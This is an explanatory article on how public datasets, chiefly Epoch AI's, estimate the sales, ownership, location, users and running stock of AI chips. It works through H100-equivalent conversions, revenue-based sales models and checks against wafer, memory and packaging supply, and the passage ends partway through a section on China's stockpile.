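# Tracking AI chips and inference compute: who owns the hardware, where it is and what it runs

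## What public AI datasets count and what they miss

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large grids of numbers. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the most common kind. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. A single chip is too small for most serious work, so companies connect thousands into a cluster that can work on one job. They put these clusters in data centres, which supply power and cooling.

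The chips do two broad kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model by processing an enormous amount of text or other data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question in ChatGPT or power a coding agent for an afternoon. Developers also use a lot of chip time to run experiments and generate data, which together with training make up research compute. "Compute" can mean either capacity, measured in operations per second, or an amount of calculation, measured in operations.

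Until recently, outsiders mostly counted large training runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, catalogues these runs, and in 2026 it also began publishing estimates of who buys, owns and uses AI chips. These estimates are easy to misread because a question like "how much compute does OpenAI have?" has several correct answers.

### One chip, five questions

For example, the software and cloud company Oracle owns an Nvidia chip in a Texas data centre and rents it to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

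Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a chip at about the time Nvidia books the revenue, which can be before a buyer such as Oracle receives it. Nvidia's direct customer may be a firm that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more after the servers reach Oracle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative industry-wide sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (a unit explained below) by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to go live, or about 12 million if they take two.

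Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the world's AI compute to five American hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch assigns them to the cloud company, so chips that OpenAI rents from Oracle count as Oracle's. As a result, OpenAI hardly appears in the ownership data, although it is one of the world's largest users of AI chips. Epoch also uses "owner" loosely. Outside investors may hold part of a data centre that it lists under one company's name, or the chips may be collateral for a loan.

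Knowing that Oracle owns a chip does not establish that the chip is in Texas, because American cloud companies often build abroad. Epoch left location out of its ownership estimates but covered it separately in October 2026, with an explorer built on customs records and domestic production figures. By that count, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

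Of the datasets on chip ownership and use, only the newest identifies OpenAI as the user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced this dataset in September. It covers five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch has to decide what counts as use, because when Microsoft runs an OpenAI model on its own chips for its own customers, those chips could be counted under either company. Epoch leaves them out of OpenAI's figure, to the extent it can tell what OpenAI's disclosures include.

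The evidence is weakest on what the chips are used for. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that research took the larger share in 2024. Those figures cover the whole fleet over a full year, and no public source would let anyone work out whether a particular chip was training a model or answering users' questions on a given day.

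Mixing up these questions leads to errors, and China is the best example. Epoch estimated in April that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate for compute located in China is about 10%. The two figures cover different periods, and the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Neither includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts at about a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026 (in April the same outlet had said more than a third). The rented chips belong in an estimate of what Chinese developers can train, but not in one of what the Chinese government could seize.

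American regulators now have to draw the same distinctions. A rule that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if Chinese companies can use more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute there, regardless of who owns the chips. The rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm could take over OpenAI's lease on the Texas chip without triggering it.

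### The H100-equivalent

A plain count of chips would treat a 2022 model and a 2026 model as the same thing. Epoch therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion uses peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that is now common in both training and inference:

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{chip's peak 8-bit rate}}{\text{H100's peak 8-bit rate}}$$

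The H100's rate is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as high, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak of 1,299 trillion, so one million of them count as about 660,000 H100e. For a chip that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses the 16-bit rate. The choice of format rarely changes the ratios much, because a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as wide.

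Epoch AI itself calls the unit an "imperfect proxy", and the trouble is that it rests entirely on one line of the specification sheet. Memory is the largest thing missing. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. The fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic, in which case a chip with a higher peak rate and the same memory is hardly any faster. Networking is missing as well: a large model does not fit on one chip, so the speed of the links between chips limits the whole group. And no chip reaches its peak in practice. How close it comes depends on the software, on how well engineers have fitted the model to the hardware, and on how often something breaks. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers about this, and tells them to judge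 the entire system, because memory bandwidth can hold back a chip with impressive peak figures. (Google sells a rival to Nvidia's chips and has a stake in how people compare them, but the point is standard engineering.)

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which takes memory and the links between chips into account. Jason Li, in a summary on Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page, combined the index with the sales data and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, the running of models on long multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold when measured in 8-bit operations. Estimates of how many AI agents the world could run that are based on H100e therefore probably understate recent growth by a wide margin. H100e may overstate the capacity of Huawei's chips, which on paper have become China's leading source of AI compute. Epoch AI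 cautions that their real performance may not match.

H100e is the right unit for a first look, but a poor basis for fine comparisons between different makers' chips, especially for inference.

### Where the intervals come from

Epoch estimates almost all of the figures above with Monte Carlo models rather than counting directly. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch converts that into a number of chips. Several inputs are uncertain. OpenAI may have rounded the figure by up to 50 megawatts either way. Epoch assumes a 10% chance that the figure includes cooling and other building loads. The chips may have gone live anywhere from half a quarter to two quarters after Nvidia sold them, which changes the mix of older and newer models. Epoch specifies a range of values for each uncertain input and how likely each value is.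 A computer then draws one value from every range, calculates the number of chips, records the result, and repeats the process many times.

The estimate is the median of the stored answers, which is 1.74 million H100e in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of answers and runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million. In the sales data, the top of most intervals is about twice the bottom.

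An interval of this kind covers only the uncertainties the modeller included. In March 2026, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after replacing inferences about one group of data centres with Amazon's own disclosures. This removed roughly 0.7 million H100e. In April, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, so chips like the one in Texas were counted twice in the ownership total. This error, which random draws could not have caught, had added about a million H100e, or 5% of the world total.

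One company can be very likely to have more Nvidia chips than another even when the intervals for their estimates overlap. Part of each interval reflects uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and a higher total would raise both estimates together. Once the total is fixed, the intervals may no longer overlap.

### How well do the catalogues cover training?

The older kind of dataset catalogues training runs. It lists models, and the main figure for each is training compute, the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train it. An outsider can estimate this by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the speed the chips achieved, or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Both methods require the developer to disclose some information.

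Public AI datasets now have gaps in both training and inference for the leading companies. A few years ago, they covered training fairly well, and the gap was mainly in inference.

The first problem is that the leading companies stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate their training compute. A footnote in Epoch AI's essay on frontier labs mentions "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025", where closed models are those whose developers don't release the parameters. In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch's trend for frontier language models is growth of roughly five times a year, which would have put the record at about 2.5×10^27 FLOP by then. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled during 2025, so it seems more likely that larger runs took place and outsiders could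 not estimate their size than that the trend broke and developers moved their chips to other work.

Hardware disclosure is patchy too, including for models that anyone can download. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) reviewed the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform. Zhipu AI was the only notable developer whose documentation recorded training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Journalists have widely reported that DeepSeek uses them too, but DeepSeek's papers do not mention it.

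Even if every developer disclosed every finished model, a dataset of models would still miss most of the computing that developers do. Final training runs account for a minority of what developers spend on research compute, according to an analysis that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in March. The rest goes to experiments, including failed ones, and to other work that model datasets don't record. By a rough calculation that assumes chips achieve 30% of their peak 8-bit rate, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed all the operations in Grok 4's training in under six days. At half that speed, to allow for training in 16-bit formats, the fleet could still have done the equivalent of more than thirty such runs in a year. OpenAI did not do this, because about half the fleet was used for inference and the rest was also needed for experiments, so a list of finished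 models accounts for only a small part of what those chips did.

The catalogues are still useful for studying long-term trends. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the compute used for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and no chip dataset goes back nearly that far.

### The public datasets side by side

The chip datasets also have gaps. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced a list of 500 clusters, but such a list can include only clusters that somebody has reported. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who charted these data, therefore treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Epoch AI's data-centre hub gives the locations of many large sites, but together these hold a minority of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers the parts that go into the chips.

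| Dataset | What it counts | Launch | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 500 AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | April 2025 | Unreported systems, especially in China |
| Data centres | Capacity and location of large sites | Late 2025 | Most of the world's AI compute |
| Chip sales | Chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | January 2026 | Whether a chip is running yet, or has retired |
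| Chip owners | Holdings of large companies, with China as one group | April 2026 | Who rents the chips, and where they are |
| Chip components | Processor wafers, memory and packaging | May 2026 | Finished chips and where they go |
| Chip users | Capacity of five frontier developers | September 2026 | All other users, probably over half of world compute |
| Chip imports | Each country's share of AI compute | October 2026 | Who uses the chips after they arrive |

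The datasets also differ in how current they are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists updates to the sales data on 24 November 2026 and to the import data on 12 November. Epoch added smuggled chips to the ownership data at the end of April, as an optional layer. The published user estimates stop at December 2025. Since then, OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and SpaceX has begun renting part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind in those estimates, 1.74 million H100e against 1.58 million, was within the margin of error when Epoch published it and may well be out of date.

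## Estimating chip sales and the stock in service

No chipmaker publishes a running count of the AI chips it sells. Nvidia does report every quarter how much money they bring in, so outsiders divide the money by the price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to do this for one type of chip at a time:

$$N_i = \frac{R \times h \times s_i}{p_i}$$

$N_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$. $R$ is Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing products, $h$ is the share from hardware, $s_i$ is the share from chip type $i$, and $p_i$ is its average price.

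Nvidia reported $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, then its newest generation, for the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025. This gives $R \times s_i$ directly. With a hardware share of 97% and a price of $37,000 per chip, it comes to about 288,000 chips. Since 65 of the quarter's 91 days fell in 2024, about 206,000 of those chips belong to the last calendar quarter of that year. Epoch AI's table, published in January 2026, lists 201,000, with a 90% interval of 172,000 to 235,000.

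### Where the inputs come from

Revenue is the firmest input. Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into computing and networking, and computing has made up 80–85% in recent years. Networking means the cables and switches that connect chips, and including it would inflate the count. In the quarter to July 2025, according to TechRadar's *This is probably the most important graph of 2025 so far* (2025), Nvidia's computing revenue slipped by 0.9% while networking brought in $7.25 billion. At $40,000 a chip, counting that money as chip sales would add about 180,000 chips that don't exist. (For 2022 Nvidia gave no explicit split, and Epoch AI assumes that computing made up 75%.)

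Software and cloud services earned about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in computing revenue in 2024, so the hardware share is somewhere between 95% and 99%.

Nvidia's fiscal 2025 ended in January 2025, so anyone who reads it as calendar 2025 dates the chips almost a year too late. This mistake has a large effect on sales estimates, because computing revenue rose from $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 to $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, and then to $111 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. Epoch AI converts to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. When sales are rising, this puts slightly too many chips in the earlier part of each quarter.

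The split between chip types comes mostly from what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls. They often give specific figures, such as Blackwell's rise from about a third of revenue to nearly 70% in a single quarter. But they don't separate every model, so Epoch AI counts the H200 with the H100, and the weaker B100 with the B200. It treats sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip, as zero.

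Server bundles are the hardest part of estimating chip sales from revenue. Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers, which also contain ordinary processors, memory and power supplies. One parts estimate puts the price of an eight-chip H100 server about 38% above the price of the eight chips alone. Dividing Nvidia's revenue by the bare chip price therefore overcounts chips, but the error is limited because firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. A 2023 estimate put Nvidia's own H100 servers at 20% of its data-centre revenue, so the extra parts made up less than 10% of that revenue. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for bundles rather than modelling the server market.

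### Chip prices

Nvidia does not publish a price list for its recent flagship chips, and large buyers negotiate discounts, so price figures come from press reports, analysts and occasional remarks by executives. The table gives Epoch AI's ranges.

| Chip | Assumed price | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.32 |
| H100 and H200, 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 | 1 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | 1 |
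| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | 1 |
| H20 (made for China), 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.15 |
| B200 | $33,000–42,000 | 2.5 |
| B300 | $38,000–49,000 | 2.5 |

The evidence for the B200's price range is loose. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that the chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Its parts cost about $6,400, so if Nvidia keeps 75–80% of the price after production costs, the price should be $25,000 to $32,000. Most buyers get the chip in a rack of 72 called the NVL72. Analysts put the rack's price at $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but some of that money pays for networking and other companies' parts. Epoch AI took $35,000 to $40,000 as a reasonable reading of the rack prices, then widened the range in a way it calls "somewhat unprincipled". The B300 range is 10–20% higher, mainly because that chip has more memory.

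Analysts cited by Reuters estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. The quarterly medians in Epoch AI's January table add up to 963,000, but the agreement is only weak confirmation because the table's price assumption draws on the same reporting.

### Checking the model against Nvidia's own totals

In late 2025 Huang said that through October, excluding China, Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) for $100 billion. That is an average of $25,000 per chip.

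Epoch AI's figures don't quite fit this. Multiplying Nvidia's computing revenue by Hopper's share in each quarter gives about $126 billion, and the number of chips then depends on the price:

$$\frac{\$126\text{ billion}}{\$30{,}000} = 4.2\text{ million} \qquad \frac{\$126\text{ billion}}{\$25{,}000} \approx 5\text{ million}$$

Huang probably would not round 5 million down to 4 million, but 4.2 million does round to 4 million. So if the $126 billion is right, the average revenue per chip was nearer $30,000. This conflicts with reports from late 2024 that put the price of an H100 at $20,000 to $25,000.

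The other $26 billion has several possible explanations. Huang may have rounded the $100 billion heavily. Part of the gap may be revenue from server parts or software. Some must be L40 sales, which the model counts as Hopper, but these would have to approach $20 billion to explain most of the gap, and one analyst forecast only $2–3 billion for 2023. The model may also attribute to Hopper some revenue that came from the A100 or Blackwell, though Nvidia's comments on the split limit how large this error could be. Epoch AI did not settle on an explanation, but it raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 above what the reports suggested.

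With those prices, the model compares with Huang's totals as follows.

| Generation | Modelled sales to October 2025 | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |

The Hopper result is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the team found in January 2026 that a bug had made its code use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug lowered the prices and raised the estimated number of Hoppers above Nvidia's disclosure, so the team raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had started. This is a sensible use of a good disclosure, but it means that the estimate's match with the disclosure isn't an independent test of the prices.

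Blackwell is the better test, and there the model's estimate of 2.54 million chips is too low. Huang's slide gave 6 million, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so his figure is equivalent to 3 million chips. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since 2.54 million chips would be about 5.1 million pieces, and a chief executive of a listed company would be more likely to round down than up. Normal model uncertainty barely explains it, if at all. Adding up the top of the 90% interval for every quarter in Epoch AI's January table gives 2.97 million, which is still slightly below Huang's figure and assumes that every quarter was wrong in the same direction.

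The model may assign too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Moving the roughly $8.5 billion for the 300,000 surplus Hoppers to Blackwell would add about 220,000 Blackwells, closing a little under half of the gap. Epoch AI also prices every Blackwell as the version used in the large racks, although the standalone B200 costs slightly less and the B100 less still. The prices may also be too high overall. To reach 3 million chips on price alone, the average would have to be about $33,000, the very bottom of the B200 range, instead of $39,000.

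The world total depends on which explanation is right. If Nvidia sold more of the slower B100s than the model includes, the number of chips rises by more than the computing power does. If the prices are too high, the total is missing up to 460,000 full-speed chips, or about 1.2 million H100e.

### Google's TPUs

Google designs TPUs for its own data centres, so for most of the period there were no TPU sales to count. But Google pays Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer, TSMC. Epoch AI therefore starts with Broadcom's accounts.

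Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in fiscal 2024. Its executives said that custom accelerators made up roughly 65–70% of this revenue, or $8–8.5 billion. The main customers were Google and Meta. Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom that year, which it had to disclose because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Google therefore spent about $7–7.5 billion. The same method gives about $13 billion of accelerator revenue for 2025. Assuming Google's share was about 90%, it spent about $12 billion on TPUs that year.

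The price is harder, since neither company publishes it. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, then works out what Broadcom would charge given its gross margin $m$, the share of the price left after production costs:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{production cost}}{1 - m}$$

A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make. At a 60% margin, Broadcom would charge $12,500, though the margin could plausibly be from 50% to 65%. The full model, which varies both the production cost and the margin, gives a median price of $12,000. Outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000, and the lowest comes from a research firm whose prices for three earlier TPUs closely match the model's.

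The model then divides the money among TPU generations, and small mistakes in this split can greatly change the estimate of computing power. A v5e provides 0.20 H100e for about $2,700 and a v6e 0.93 H100e for about $4,100, so a dollar spent on the v6e buys three times as much compute. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed the mix and slightly lowered the margins in the model, after experts said that Google switches production from one generation to the next faster than the model had assumed. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, but their estimated combined computing power rose by 36%.

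Since then Broadcom has taken on more work that isn't for Google. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that it has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* adds that chips for Meta and TPUs for Anthropic are ramping up. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in the following quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025. Google has also started selling TPU systems to outside customers, including at least a million TPUs for Anthropic by SemiAnalysis's account. Broadcom's accelerator revenue used to come mostly from TPUs, but it is now harder for outsiders to separate TPU revenue from the rest. Epoch AI estimates that about 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e, twice that shipped in the second quarter.

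### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon mostly keeps its Trainium chips and rents them out. On 5 February 2026 it said that over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed".

"Landed" might mean delivered or running. If it means running, the number of chips delivered was higher. The figure also appears to date from early February, so the number at the end of December was probably a bit lower. These small timing errors would partly offset each other, and Epoch AI suggests an allowance of about 10%.

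The earlier estimate of 2.5 million shows how indirect evidence can go wrong. Epoch AI had used satellite images and statements from Amazon to estimate that two campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It also sketched a model of the world total, which assumed that the campuses held 70–85% of the Trainium2 chips used by Anthropic, and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. This gave 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. If the campus estimate was right, the two sites held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, not the 58% implied by the midpoints of the assumed shares.

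Amazon's figure was inside that interval, but Epoch AI had publicly expressed more confidence than the interval implied. In the notes to its January table, it wrote that it was "relatively confident" that shipments had exceeded 2 million.

Estimates for Amazon's other chips remain close to guesswork. Epoch AI left out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, for lack of evidence. Estimates for the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024 range from 200,000 to a million. These chips are slow, so even a million of them would provide only about 20% of the computing power of all Amazon-designed chips.

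### How well outsiders know each maker's sales

AMD's AI chip sales are hard to estimate because the company combines revenue from its Instinct AI chips with revenue from ordinary server processors. It disclosed that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, but for 2025 Epoch AI has to guess the split. For the second quarter, it puts Instinct at 25–40% of data-centre revenue, a wide range that doesn't yet include uncertainty about prices.

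From best to worst, the five main makers rank roughly as follows.

| Maker | Basis of the estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported computing revenue and reported prices | Blackwell count 15% below Nvidia's figure |
| Amazon | Disclosed Trainium2 total | One date and one generation |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue and a modelled price | Mix of TPU generations |
| AMD | Estimated share of revenue and reported prices | Split between AI chips and other processors |
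| Huawei | Counts by outside analysts | Fourfold disagreement about 2025 |

Epoch AI also has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures, but puts Amazon last. Amazon's placement made sense before the February disclosure but now seems out of date. The widths of the intervals mostly match the order in the table. For the second quarter of 2025, the top of the interval is 1.4 times the bottom for Nvidia's B200, 1.6 times for Google's v6e and 2.1 times for AMD's MI300X. Huawei's intervals look as narrow as Nvidia's, but they aren't based on a revenue model, and Epoch AI warns against taking them too literally.

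The Chinese designer Cambricon published exact unit sales for 2025 in its annual report, so its count is better documented than Nvidia's. It sold 117,436 units, of which about 110,000 were data-centre AI chips. But those chips add up to only about 29,000 H100e, and reports of their peak speed differ.

Several makers are missing, including Meta and Microsoft with their in-house chips, Intel, and start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks they probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute, but its research into most of them was fairly shallow.

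### From chips sold to chips running

To get from sales to the stock in service, the chips that are installed and running, one has to make three subtractions:

$$\text{in service} = \text{sold} - \text{in inventory} - \text{not yet deployed} - \text{retired}$$

An estimate's starting point determines which inventory it includes. A count of chips produced includes those still in the maker's warehouse. Cambricon produced 127,673 chips in 2025, about 10,000 more than it sold. A count based on revenue leaves out unsold chips like these but includes chips held by server assemblers.

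Chips also take time to install. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months from delivery to start earning money from them, and by late 2025 it said this had fallen to weeks. Neither figure includes the time between Nvidia's sale and delivery to CoreWeave. Epoch AI therefore assumes that chips start running one or two quarters after they are sold. For the end of 2025, it estimates that about 16 million H100e were running if the lag is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

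A few months' delay removes so much because most of the chips are new. If the total sold grows by a factor $g$ each year, and chips take $L$ years to go live, the running share is

$$\frac{\text{in service}}{\text{sold}} = g^{-L}$$

Cumulative chip sales roughly tripled in 2025. With $g = 3$, 76% of the chips sold are running if the lag is one quarter, and 58% if it is two quarters. These shares are close to those calculated from the sales data.

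Retirements matter far less, for the same reason. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years and doesn't subtract any retirements. Its January table lists a total of about 280,000 H100e for 2022. If all those chips had stopped working by the end of 2025, the world total would fall by 1.4%. If every chip sold in 2023 had also stopped working, which is an unrealistically harsh assumption, the total would fall by about 8%. The uncertainty about lag, at 4 million H100e, is therefore much larger than any plausible uncertainty about lifetimes.

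Assumptions about how long AI chips last have little effect on the estimated number in service while sales grow quickly, but they would matter if growth slowed. If chips last four years and cumulative sales triple every year, chips past retirement age make up about 1% of all those ever sold. If cumulative sales grew by 50% a year instead, they would make up 20%.

### The world total and its growth

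The dataset launched on 8 January 2026 with a total of more than 15 million H100e (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). At the time, Nvidia's accounts covered only the period to October 2025. The latest stated world total is Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100e for the end of 2025. Chipmakers sold more than half of that during 2025.

In January Epoch AI reported that total capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, but it had fitted this trend to the compute sold each quarter. In October 2026 it looked at quarterly additions again and found growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. The two results are compatible because the January trend includes 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT, while the October trend starts after that surge.

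Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the signs of a slowdown weren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked any revenue from its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

Nvidia's accounts give a rough check on the rate. Its data-centre revenue was $89 billion in that quarter, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026), or 2.2 times the $41 billion of a year earlier. AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more compute per dollar each year, so the revenue would represent about 2.8 times as much compute. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the revenue includes networking, a growing part of Nvidia's business.

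If additions kept growing 2.5-fold through 2026, cumulative sales would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of the year. About 40 million of them would be running, assuming chips enter service one quarter after they are sold. These figures extrapolate from the 2025 total, so they carry over any error in it, including the unexplained shortfall in Blackwell chips.

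## Checking chip counts against factory inputs

Several factories make the parts of an AI chip, and outsiders have some idea of how many they make. If an estimate of chip sales implies more parts than the factories produced, the estimate is too high. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists checking the revenue-based sales estimates this way as one purpose of its component data.

The processor starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints many copies of a circuit on the wafer, which is then cut into pieces called dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. TSMC then joins the processor dies and memory stacks on a base of fine wiring, in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large processor dies with eight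 memory stacks.

Each of these inputs limits the number of finished chips:

$$\text{chips} \le \frac{\text{wafers} \times \text{dies per wafer} \times \text{yield}}{\text{dies per chip}}$$

$$\text{chips} \le \frac{\text{memory stacks}}{\text{stacks per chip}} \qquad \text{chips} \le \text{packaging wafers} \times \text{packages per wafer}$$

Yield is the share of dies that work. Packaging sometimes fails too, which wastes the dies and memory in the package, so all three limits have to be multiplied by the packaging yield. The lowest of the three results is the most chips a company can make.

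Take Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has two processor dies of about 665 mm² each and 128 GB of memory, or eight stacks of 16 GB. By geometry, about 77 of these dies fit on a wafer. Most of them will be defective if the manufacturing process is immature, because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm², for which it assumes a yield of 70%. With the same density of flaws, the yield of the 910C's die would be

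$$0.7^{665/137} \approx 18\%$$

That leaves about 14 good dies per wafer, enough for seven chips.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts in its baseline case that Huawei will use at most 20,000 wafers a month. Over a year, that would supply good dies for about 1.6 million chips. If 80% of them survived packaging, Huawei would have 1.3 million finished 910Cs and would have used up 13 million memory stacks. Patel and colleagues count the same number of foreign stacks obtained by China in total, so Huawei could keep up this rate for one year before it needed a large new source of memory.

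### From chip sales to parts

Epoch AI's component model covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. It estimates when each chip was made from the quarterly sales in the sales dataset. The model assumes that TSMC finishes the processor wafer ten weeks before the sale and that the chip enters packaging eight weeks before the sale. For chips sold in a given quarter, it therefore assigns about 77% of the processor wafers and two thirds of the packaging and memory to the previous quarter.

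Without this shift, the model would compare too few chips with the factories' output when sales are growing. Epoch AI puts shipments of Amazon's Trainium2 at 335,000 in the last quarter of 2025 and projects 390,000 for the next. Two thirds of the later chips and one third of the earlier ones add up to 372,000 chips packaged in the last quarter of 2025, 11% more than Amazon received in that quarter.

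Some chips use up parts long before they appear in sales data, and some never appear there. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Nvidia also wrote down $1.9 billion of H20s after the United States restricted their sale to China in April 2025. Companies record unsold goods at production cost, so Epoch AI divided the $1.9 billion by the cost of an H20's parts and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches separate reports of how many were left unsold. Together, the unsold H200s and H20s amount to roughly 800,000 H100e.

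Next, the model multiplies the number of chips by the quantity of parts in each one. A B300 has 288 GB of memory, worth about $4,300 at $15 per gigabyte, while an H100 has 80 GB. The model measures memory in dollars because the best public figures for total supply are in dollars. The last step is to compare the result with estimates of how much the world's factories produced.

| Part | Basis of the supply estimate | Share used by the four designers in 2025 |
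|---|---|---|
| Advanced processor wafers | TSMC's wafer revenue divided by price, scaled up for other foundries | about 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | Reported capacity at the end of each year, with a straight line in between | about 87% |
| HBM | A memory maker's HBM revenue divided by its market share | about 90% |

For example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from wafers made with its 3 nm process in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, close to the 385,000 that SemiAnalysis separately estimated. Epoch AI has also given slightly different shares for the four designers, with more than 90% of packaging and about 12% of processor wafers. In both versions, AI chips used nearly all of the packaging and memory but only a small part of the advanced wafers.

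The scarcest component changed from packaging to memory during the period. The four designers used 98–99% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity around the start of 2025, but TSMC expanded quickly and the designers' share fell to about 84% by the end of the year. Their share of memory rose to 97%, mainly because each Blackwell chip needs so much of it. This pattern may not have lasted. The component data end in December 2025, but the think tank IFP reports that wafers, memory and packaging were all heavily oversubscribed in 2026, with some customers offering double the normal price.

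### The remainder and China's stockpile

Epoch AI subtracts the four designers' use from total supply and labels the remainder "Other". It includes purchases by companies outside the model, such as Huawei, along with idle capacity, suppliers' stocks and any errors in the estimates.

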